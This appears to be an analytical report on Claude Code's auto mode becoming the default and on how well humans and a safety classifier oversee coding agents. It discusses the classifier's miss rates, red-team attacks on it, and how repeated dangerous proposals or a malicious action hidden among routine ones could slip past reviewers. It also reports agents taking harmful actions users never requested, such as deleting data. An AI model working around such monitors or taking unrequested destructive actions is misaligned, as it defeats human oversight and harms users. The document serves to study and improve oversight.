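In August Anthropic compared the safety of auto mode with that of "an average user clicking through prompts" and reported that auto mode did at least as well on every measure. In one experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid testers blocked 13.6%. The August comparison did not include a careful reviewer, against whom auto mode had looked worse in March.

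There are good reasons to use the average user here. In March people had to seek out auto mode, so it made sense to tell each group what it would gain or lose. A default applies to everyone who leaves the settings alone, and most of them are presumably closer to the average than to an ideal reviewer.

But some users can be worse off even when the average improves. Suppose that nine users in ten barely look and catch 5% of dangerous commands, while the tenth reads everything and catches 95%. Together they catch 14%, close to what Anthropic's testers managed. A classifier that catches 89% helps the first nine a great deal and leaves the tenth slightly worse off. The tenth user can avoid this loss by returning to Manual with a keystroke, if they know about the change and care. To measure the loss, Anthropic could have kept its March comparator and run the August test on experienced engineers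 who knew they were looking for dangerous commands.

Anthropic has not claimed that the classifier matches a careful expert. In March it said that auto mode was no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Following this advice now takes more initiative, because users have to recognise in advance that a task is high-stakes and change the mode. Under the old default, Claude Code stopped before a risky command whether or not the user had thought about the stakes.

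Some engineers have given up approval of routine commands but kept it for the actions that would be hardest to take back. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies on Anthropic's behalf. Chad Kunsman of the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each command by hand. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all the code he writes, but reviews each comment himself before Claude sends feedback on a colleague's work. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so they are probably more satisfied with it and more thoughtful about settings than most users.

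### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's February 2026 study offers evidence of how much approval people had already given up before the default changed. It used two sources of data from late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions, but only for one product that people use mostly for programming. Through Anthropic's API, they could see agents built by thousands of customers, but only as separate tool calls that they couldn't join into sessions. They randomly sampled 998,481 of these calls and, for privacy reasons, had Claude classify them rather than read the underlying conversations themselves.

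One measure was how long Claude works in a single turn, from when it starts until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggested that it fell because a doubling of the user base had brought in different people, and because users had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

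The near-doubling in run length that Anthropic listed first among its findings describes a very small share of use. The typical user in early 2026 was not leaving an agent to run unattended for hours. The increase still matters, because more can go wrong in a 45-minute run than in a 45-second one.

The other main figures are about approval itself. This table shows them next to the June 2026 settings data that Anthropic published with its August announcement.

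| Finding | What Anthropic counted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions for newer users and over 40% by 750 sessions | Interactive Claude Code sessions of people who joined after 19 September 2025 | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| Interruptions in 5% of turns for newer users and around 9% for more experienced ones | Turns in those sessions | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
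| A person apparently involved in 73% of actions; 0.8% of actions apparently irreversible | Tool calls by customers' agents | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
| 25% start in bypass mode | Interactive Claude Code sessions | June 2026 |
| 49.5% have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt | Active command-line users | June 2026 |
| 62% have used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | Claude Code users | June 2026 |

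The rows in the table can't be read as a trend because they count different things. The 40% from the winter and the 25% from June don't show a fall in full automatic approval, since the first figure describes heavy users and the second covers everyone's sessions. The 20% and 49.5% don't show a rise either, since the first is a share of sessions and the second a share of people. The 62% also counts somebody who clicked "don't ask again" once, a year ago, the same as somebody who has used bypass mode every day since.

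Users can write rules that let Claude run shell commands, which are instructions typed to the computer's operating system, without asking. A narrow rule, such as one that only lets Claude run a project's tests, gives up very little control. But 5% of users had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed any command that runs a programming language such as Python. Anthropic considered the two essentially equivalent in practice, since a Python program can delete files or send data out. Nearly everyone who had written a rule for shell commands had therefore written a very broad one. Some may only have wanted to stop approving harmless Python scripts, without realising that they were allowing almost anything.

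The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This is the only June figure that measures change over time, and it suggests that people were loosening their settings quite fast before Anthropic changed the default. It doesn't separate existing users who wrote a new rule from new users who arrived with different habits.

### Who the new default affects

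Because of these settings, auto mode did not always replace human approval. A user who had allowed all Python commands was already letting Claude run them without review. Claude Code sets aside such broad rules in auto mode, so the classifier reviews commands that nobody reviewed before.

People in bypass mode would gain even more, but a new default does little to move them out of it. Those who had saved another starting mode keep it unless they accept the invitation to switch, and anyone who launches the program with the "dangerously" option still gets bypass mode. The new default applies automatically to people who had never chosen a starting mode. Some of them had written broad rules, some clicked yes to everything, and some read each command before approving it. Only the last group gives up much actual review, and the June data don't show how large that group is.

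Anthropic's own staff had made the change earlier. According to Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default*, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote in August that he and his team had used auto mode exclusively for many months, and that he couldn't imagine going back to permission prompts. They know the product's weaknesses better than anybody, so their choice is some evidence in its favour. But unlike most customers, they have colleagues who can fix the classifier when it gets something wrong.

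### Why the total can rise when nobody changes

Even a single measure, collected the same way each month, could mislead. Suppose that newer users automatically approve everything in 20% of their sessions and experienced users in 40%, as in Anthropic's study. If newer users account for 70% of all sessions, the overall rate is

0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 40% = 26%.

A few months later, some of the newer users have become experienced and fewer people are joining, so that newer users account for only 40% of sessions. Now the overall rate is

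0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 40% = 32%.

The overall rate has risen by six points because heavy users now make up more of the total, although neither group's rate has changed. If the rates reflect lasting differences between light and heavy users, no individual has changed either. A newspaper could still mistakenly report that users are abandoning oversight.

The reverse can also happen, and for a fast-growing product it may be more likely. If an influx of newer users again brought their share to 70% of sessions, while their rate rose to 24% and experienced users' rate rose to 46%, the overall rate would fall from 32% to about 31%, even though both groups were using automatic approval more than before. A steady overall rate is therefore poor evidence that people's habits haven't changed.

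Anthropic avoided part of this problem by reporting the rate at each level of experience. But the whole rise could still occur if the users who reach 750 sessions were more likely to approve everything automatically from the start. Suppose 100 people sign up, and 20 approve everything automatically from the first day while the other 80 never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the others do, the rate rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing a setting.

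Selection is a serious possible explanation for the gradual rise, because few casual users would reach 750 sessions. The figures cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in those five months averaged about five a day, including weekends. Anthropic said the rise suggested "a steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledged that some users may simply have been changing the product's settings to suit a preference for independence. To separate growing trust from selection, researchers would need to follow the same people from their first session and compare each person's later behaviour with their earlier behaviour.

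### Human involvement in other people's agents

The API figures cover a much wider range of agents and look reassuring at first. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of tool calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible, and Anthropic gave the example of emailing a customer.

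The 73% is probably too high, though. The researchers checked Claude's classifications and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement that wasn't there. For example, an agent that moderates online comments handles text written by people who have no control over the agent. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates as upper bounds. The estimates also measure involvement, which is looser than approval, because a person can set a task and answer a question or two without approving any particular action.

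On the other hand, some customers may have a later reviewer whom Anthropic cannot see, and some of the most alarming actions were probably security tests. The sample also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps because it counts each tool call separately. A programming agent that edits files a hundred times therefore counts a hundred times as much as an agent that makes one large payment.

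Although 0.8% is a small share, it comes to roughly 8,000 actions that looked irreversible in this sample alone. Human involvement was also lower on more complex tasks, where it is hardest to foresee what an agent will do. It appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggested that step-by-step approval becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users, who grant more independence, may bring more of the complex tasks.

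Claude's own questions are another source of oversight. The February study found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of its stops, Claude offered the user a choice of approaches in 35% and sought approval or confirmation in 11%. Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight but cautioned that Claude might not be stopping at the right moments.

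Auto mode also reduces this kind of oversight. According to the November documentation, it "nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions", although Claude still asks when the user's instructions depend on it. The classifier can decide in the user's place whether a command is dangerous, but it can't ask her which of two reasonable ways to build a feature she wants. The February figures predate this change, so they may overstate how often Claude consults people now.

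### Who decides what to build

People can also direct an agent in ways other than approving its actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It separated planning decisions, such as which approach to take and when a job is finished, from execution decisions, such as which files to edit and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

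Permission prompts mostly cover execution, which people had largely handed over already, even in sessions where they still clicked to approve. The loss of prompts therefore looks less dramatic, since a person can make nearly all the important decisions about a project without approving each step. But some execution decisions are important too, because a single badly chosen command can delete the project.

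The study also found that each instruction led to about five actions when Claude rated the user a novice and about 12 when it rated the user an expert. People who understand a task can describe more of it at once, so a longer run may reflect a better instruction rather than a more trusting user. The study excluded unattended use, which Anthropic called a substantial share of activity. The February figures on approval and interruption and the June figure on bypass mode also cover only interactive sessions, so none of these numbers apply to unattended runs, where nobody is present to approve actions.

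### Is there a "deployment overhang"?

Anthropic concluded in the February study that a significant "deployment overhang" exists, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* noted that OpenAI makes a similar argument, as does Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. All three companies sell AI products and benefit when customers use them for more, so the measurements behind the claim deserve scrutiny.

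As evidence of an overhang, Anthropic pointed out that the length of the longest turns grew smoothly. It reasoned that if better models alone explained the growth, the length should jump with each release, so people must also have been learning to use more of what existing models could do. That is plausible, but it is weak support for an overhang, because users may take weeks to try longer tasks after a new model comes out. A series of sudden improvements in capability would then produce a smooth rise in use.

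Anthropic also drew on improving results among its own staff, and on an estimate from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledged that the two numbers are not directly comparable, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time Claude ran. If Claude takes 30 minutes to do a job that takes a programmer five hours, a 30-minute turn already uses all the capability METR measured, and there is no overhang.

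The success rate matters too. A model that fails half the time on five-hour tasks can attempt them alone, but that isn't enough to say it can handle them, and few people would want to rely on its results without checking them.

People may give a model little autonomy because they withhold it or because the task needs little. Most turns are short at least partly because most requests are small. Correcting the spelling on a web page takes a model a few seconds, however much the user trusts it. The gap between what models can do and what people use them for would be large even if every user had switched off every permission prompt. A researcher could measure how much autonomy people needlessly withhold by giving the same tasks to users with and without permission prompts, and checking whether the prompts prevented any harm or only slowed the work. Anthropic's data on turn lengths don't measure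 this, but they do show that people use models for much less than the hardest tasks on which developers test them.

### Beyond Claude Code

Other developers also let their agents work without approval prompts. By July 2026 OpenAI's Codex had an "Auto-review" mode as well as full access, and a test that Anthropic commissioned treated Auto-review as the counterpart of auto mode. In 2025 Google's Gemini command-line agent and the code editor Cursor both had options called "YOLO" ("you only live once") for running commands without asking. Anthropic and its competitors were evidently responding to the same impatience with prompts, although the existence of a setting is poor evidence of how many people use it.

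Before auto mode came out, Zhou had started building his own version at Nuro, one of the customers that didn't wait for the vendors. His colleagues disliked monitoring approval prompts, but the company considered bypass mode too dangerous to allow. Zhou's prototype sent each pending action to a small AI model, which approved the routine ones (about 90%) and passed anything sensitive to a person over Slack. It was more conservative than what replaced it, since a person still decided on every sensitive action.

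Not all of the evidence points towards less supervision. Anthropic's February study cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that the agents companies had deployed tended to be simple and supervised by people. The survey predates auto mode, and companies that run agents for their own customers have more to lose than a programmer working on a copy of some code. It is still a useful check on figures that come mostly from enthusiastic users of one coding tool.

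### From approving commands to reviewing finished code

Programmers who stop approving each command can usually still step in later. On many projects, a change begins as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reads before it joins the main version of the code. Zhou described starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m., and finding three pull requests in the morning. He had approved none of the commands, but he could still reject all three pull requests. According to Anthropic's August announcement, engineers at Adobe also receive finished pull requests from agents that run in auto mode.

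A reviewer who checks the work at the end can see the whole change at once, run the tests, and avoid judging each command before knowing where it leads. But this review covers only the code. If the agent deleted a database or sent a file to the wrong place during the night, rejecting the pull request won't undo it. A final review can replace approval of each action only if something else, such as a sandbox or the classifier, limits what the agent does before the review.

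The default rules for Anthropic's auto mode classifier protect this final review, but less fully than they did at first. In March they blocked Claude from "pushing directly to main", which means adding code to the main version without a pull request, and Anthropic listed this as a way of bypassing review. By November they allowed Claude to push to any ordinary branch of the project it was working on, including the main one. They still blocked it from merging a pull request that no human had approved, approving its own pull request, and disabling the automated tests.

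The new rule is convenient for people who work alone, because they often add code directly to the main version and have no colleague to review it. On a shared project it removes a safeguard, because code pushed directly can join the main version before anybody has read it, unless the project's settings require a pull request. The classifier still checks such pushes for problems like leaked passwords, and many companies protect their main branch. But a team that relied on Anthropic's March default to enforce its reviews now has to protect the branch itself or write a rule that makes Claude ask first.

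This matters more as agents write more of the world's software. In its June study, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with signs of coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Those signs show that an agent took part, but not whether anyone reviewed its work. To measure review, researchers would have to distinguish between changes that a second person approved, changes that the agent's own user merged, and changes that went straight into the main version. Even a recorded approval may be only a quick click, like an approved permission prompt.

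## Does a person who approves every action catch the dangerous ones?

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August its figure was 97%, which Anthropic thought suggested that many people were approving by reflex. It also reported that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with only 3% of individual permission requests.

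An approval rate alone can't show whether people are paying attention, because most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledged. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 prompts ask for something dangerous. A reviewer who reads everything and refuses only those two approves 99.8% of prompts, almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who accepts everything unread. The rise from 93% to 97% may mean that users became careless, or that Claude proposed fewer foolish commands.

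The figure for plans is better evidence that people read what they are asked to approve. But people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. About 65% said it was because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Someone who rejects a plan for a new web page might still miss a command that deletes the backups. To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, researchers have to show them some and count the refusals.

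### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic ran such an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through a session in a purpose-built test environment, each tester saw a permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

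The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. Subtraction shows that the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
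| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue may explain the fall, though part of it may reflect who reaches 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get through more of them. But even early in a session, testers missed about five dangerous commands in six, which fatigue can't explain.

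The testers had less at stake than most users because they weren't working on their own projects. A deleted database wouldn't have harmed them, and an engineer responsible for her employer's data probably checks more closely. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this usually makes people more careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product just before making it the default. A company in that position makes many small choices, such as which commands to include, that can favour the product without any dishonesty. The tasks were artificial too, and Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026) complain in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that most experiments on human oversight of AI use artificial tasks and indirect measures.

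In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) reports an experiment run outside Anthropic. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went further than they should have. The 34 people who approved each action by hand let through 96 of the 238 overreaching actions and refused the rest, about 60%. That refusal rate is more than four times that of Anthropic's testers.

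The difference is probably due largely to how common the bad actions were. When seven of 18 actions are suspect, participants soon learn to look closely. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, which is much closer to ordinary work. I would therefore treat 13.6% as a rough estimate for people doing dull work with little at stake. I expect a motivated engineer to do better, but I don't know by how much.

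In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share was 36% for using the internet or connected services and 21% for reading passwords or other sensitive files. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved some type of action without close review.

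Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The percentages are rough, because the sample wasn't representative and people were describing their own behaviour. But the survey gives no reason to think that warning people about risky commands would make them read the prompts.

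### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model then graded how harmful the agent's actions were, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for them. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took an action rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

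People were working on their own projects, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of the experiment. But users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, and the people who chose it may have been more experienced or doing different work. Users in manual mode also didn't necessarily read each command, since about half of users had rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

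The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they can mislead if the safety systems flag one mode more readily than the other. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because the auto mode sessions ran longer. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be 63, and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions would be 72. Auto mode would have the lower percentage but more sessions with serious harm. If the systems flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the percentages suggest. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the flagging rates, so the comparison only weakly supports the experiment.

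### What the classifier misses

The classifier also makes mistakes, some because of a deliberate trade-off. In the March version, a fast first stage leaned towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsidered whatever the first had flagged. The second stage cut the false alarm rate on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate on the 52 real dangerous actions from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer interruptions, much as a user does when she stops reading prompts.

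A person who pays attention can catch dangerous actions that the classifier would let through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up" a pull request, the classifier might take this as permission to overwrite the code's history. The user knows what she meant, so she could catch the mistake by reading the approval prompt. Some of the 52 cases were in the collection because an employee had refused the action.

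The miss rate depends heavily on the test. Besides the 17% in March and the 11% in the August experiment, Anthropic reported that the March classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. By August, Anthropic had strengthened the classifier after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks. The paper attributes the difference to its different workload and does not treat it as contradicting Anthropic's results.

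These tests used different material, so they don't form a trend. They suggest that the classifier works best when a command is plainly dangerous, as in the experiment with testers, and has more trouble with ordinary-looking commands that the user never meant to allow.

### How much extra work would cancel the advantage?

People may give an agent more work, and leave it alone for longer, once they no longer have to answer prompts. More work creates more chances for something to go wrong, so a better check could still let more dangerous commands through. In the experiment, people missed 910 commands and the classifier missed 116. Since

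910 ÷ 116 ≈ 7.8,

auto mode would let more dangerous commands through only if the longer unattended work led to over 7.8 times as many attempts.

According to Anthropic, business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. If dangerous attempts also rose by 25%, the number that got through would still be 84% lower than under manual approval. Dangerous attempts could rise faster than completed pull requests, though, because people may also delegate harder tasks and watch them less.

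Auto mode could also give Claude several chances to get a dangerous action approved. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to reach the same goal. But if it instead proposed three equally dangerous commands, and the classifier had an independent 11% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through would be about 30%. Anthropic tells Claude not to work around a block, and Claude Code returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row. Both measures limit the problem, but the second returns the decision to a person who may have stopped reading prompts.

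The break-even figure of 7.8 also depends on the reviewer, so the table recalculates it for other miss rates. The 5% rate represents a hypothetical, very careful reviewer. The other rates come from tests that used different commands, so the results are only rough.

| Dangerous commands that people miss | Break-even if the classifier misses 11% | Break-even if it misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 86%, as among Anthropic's testers | 7.8 | 5.0 |
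| 40%, as in Yan's experiment | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| 5%, for a very careful reviewer | 0.5 | 0.3 |

For the very careful reviewer, the figure is below 1, which means that auto mode lets more dangerous commands through even if the agent does no extra work. For every other reviewer in the table, the agent would have to attempt at least twice as many commands for that to happen.

Counting commands also leaves out how much damage each one does. One leaked customer database can matter more than hundreds of deleted test files. The real break-even figure would be lower than 7.8 if the classifier's 116 misses were worse on average than the testers' 910, and higher if they were milder. Anthropic's figures from flagged sessions suggest that severe harm was also less common in auto mode, but those figures have the selection problems already described.

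The calculation also ignores correlated errors. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful on the commands it missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so adding an inattentive person to the classifier would have made almost no difference.

The classifier's errors can also be correlated across customers. A thousand engineers who review commands by hand will overlook different things on different days. If they all rely on one classifier, a type of command that it misclassifies can get through everywhere, and an attacker who finds that weakness can exploit it repeatedly. However, Anthropic can fix the weakness for every customer at once, which it can't do for human reviewers' mistakes. Relying on one classifier therefore probably means fewer failures overall but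 a greater chance that many happen together.

### Why attention fades

Engineers knew about this problem long before AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Bainbridge observed that the more an automated system can do, the more its human operator loses the skill and awareness needed to step in. An engineer who types every command herself would probably notice an odd one, but after a year of approving an agent's commands, she may no longer remember which server holds the customer data, which she needs to know when a bad command appears.

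A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Permission prompts encourage this because the agent has already chosen the command and the user only has to agree. People also pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Their attention can decline within an afternoon, which is consistent with the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. Losing a skill takes much longer, so an experiment with single sessions couldn't detect it.

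*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly people can relax. Its 36 participants each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal, and participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

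These are small numbers, and checking code is different from approving commands. But if people can't tell when they have stopped checking properly, telling them to stay alert won't help much. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed beforehand described the change: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train models on users' approvals, approvals from tired users count as successes, and models learn to write plans that are easy to skim. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, but reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions and asks the person to authorise them.

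That reply explains why agents are harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that supervising them erodes people's skills. The evidence that AI tools cause lasting harm is thinner, and some of it comes from users' own reports and an early study of people writing essays. If skills do decline, oversight would probably suffer. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners resolved 17%, but the groups had only seven and six people.

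Even attentive users can miss dangerous actions, because many prompts give them little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31 the prompts were uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang et al., 2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. Products tend to explain more when they ask about a file edit or a whole plan. Poor information may be one reason Anthropic's testers missed so much even when they were fresh.

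### Does approval have to go?

If people approve nearly everything, that justifies removing human approval only if no better form of it exists. Anthropic's experiment compared a person who approves each command with a classifier that decides alone. It didn't test software that asks people rarely, only before actions that could do serious damage, and explains the consequences.

Asking a person to approve fewer actions could, in theory, catch more of the dangerous ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches everything up to a set number of reviews, then tires. With that number set at 25, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review, reaching 50% after 50 reviews and eventually a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer checked all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer checked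 only the riskiest 64% of actions and so was less tired when reviewing the dangerous ones. An attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among dozens of harmless requests.

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and was not tested on people. It also depends heavily on the assumption that a fresh reviewer misses nothing. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early on. If the prompts stay as they are, asking less often might raise the catch rate from 5% to 17%, which is still very poor. Checkpoints would have to become more informative as well as less frequent.

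Some evidence suggests how to improve checkpoints. Wu and colleagues found that developers who look at a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code are less likely to approve several sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without careful checking. This is only a correlation, but the comparison does give people something concrete to check. Most of the developers (65%) also wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone, and warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may just have been tired.

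Software may also be better than users at deciding when an agent should ask for confirmation. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) placed checkpoints within a task based on how often the agent made mistakes. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred this to a single confirmation at the end, and it saved time. Many considered filling a shopping cart too trivial to check, although the agent often failed at it. The study is encouraging, but users' preference for these checkpoints doesn't show that they would catch dangerous actions at them.

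Having people decide earlier doesn't necessarily help. In Yan's experiment, one group wrote four rules in advance about what the agent could do. Among the first 94 participants, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did, even though the rule writers could think carefully before the work began. Approving a plan may work poorly for a similar reason, because the agent can still do something the plan doesn't mention.

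Mitchell and colleagues propose several ways to keep reviewers alert, such as reviewing related actions together, rotating people between tasks and planting known errors to see who notices them. Feedback from planted errors may work. Participants in the programming study caught 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions did, though practice may explain some of the improvement. But planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and managers could use the results to judge staff. Users may also dislike a product that deliberately slows them down.

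Developers also have to decide whose decision stands when a person and a classifier disagree. In Anthropic's experiment, requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands. If the testers could have overruled the classifier and had given the same answers, only 137 would have been stopped. People would probably be more careful if they knew the classifier had objected, but some would still approve. When their agent had an automated reviewer, Yan's participants approved 46% of the overreaching actions that reached them as prompts.

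When auto mode blocks an action, Claude may ask the user for permission to go ahead. But Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so the user can't allow this with a reflexive click. She has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

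## What is the case that more autonomy is justified?

In Anthropic's experiment, people who approved actions by hand missed most of the dangerous ones, so removing their prompts may reduce safety only slightly. This is only an argument against prompts, so defenders of more autonomy also need reasons to trust the agents. They have offered four: the early warnings concerned much stronger systems, results improved as people stepped in less, models and safeguards got better, and gradual use is the best way to discover the risks.

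### The early warnings concerned stronger systems

Tegmark complained in 2023 that the industry had broken its own rule about internet access. Defenders can reply that the rule was roughly to keep an AI offline if it could do serious harm online. GPT-3 couldn't, so OpenAI didn't break the rule by connecting the model to the web.

The WebGPT paper supports this reading. Its warning about more serious risks from "much more capable models" cites *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that far surpass people. Even WebGPT's critics accepted that GPT-3 was harmless online. The reply is therefore convincing for 2021. Someone who thinks OpenAI abandoned a norm that year would need to show that the norm covered models as weak as GPT-3.

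But a conditional rule can start to apply while people carry on as before, if models become more capable or gain more access. In METR's January 2026 estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI connected to plugins in 2023, had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave the equivalent task length for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as at least 16 hours. That is more than 250 times as long, though METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Over the same period, developers extended models' access from web pages to whole computers.

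Defenders could answer that a model that can often finish two days of programming can't necessarily do something dangerous, such as break out of a sandbox, so perhaps the condition still isn't met. That may be right, but to show it, a developer would have to test each new model for dangerous abilities with the access it will actually have. GPT-3's weakness is not evidence that newer models are safe. And because nobody ever specified how capable a model must be for the rule to apply, two people can look at the same test results and disagree about whether it now does.

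### Results improved as people stepped in less

Anthropic's figures for its own staff are some evidence that developers and users have not loosened control recklessly. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Reckless loosening might have led to more failures and more interventions. Anthropic concluded that users were granting Claude more autonomy and, at least inside the company, getting better outcomes.

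These were real tasks, and a badly supervised agent would probably waste the most work on the hardest ones. But Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged whether each task had succeeded, and its ratings of its own work may be too high. A constant bias wouldn't produce a doubling, though it could inflate both rates. Anthropic's post also reports the doubling without giving the rates themselves. The success rate could have risen from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, and only the second would make it sensible to leave the agent alone with a hard task.

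It is also unclear what caused what. Anthropic released several stronger models in those months, including Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Better models would succeed more often and need less correction, even if nobody had decided to supervise them less. That would still favour justified updating, since people would be stepping in less often because Claude needed less help. But it wouldn't show that the same agents do better, or are safer, with less control.

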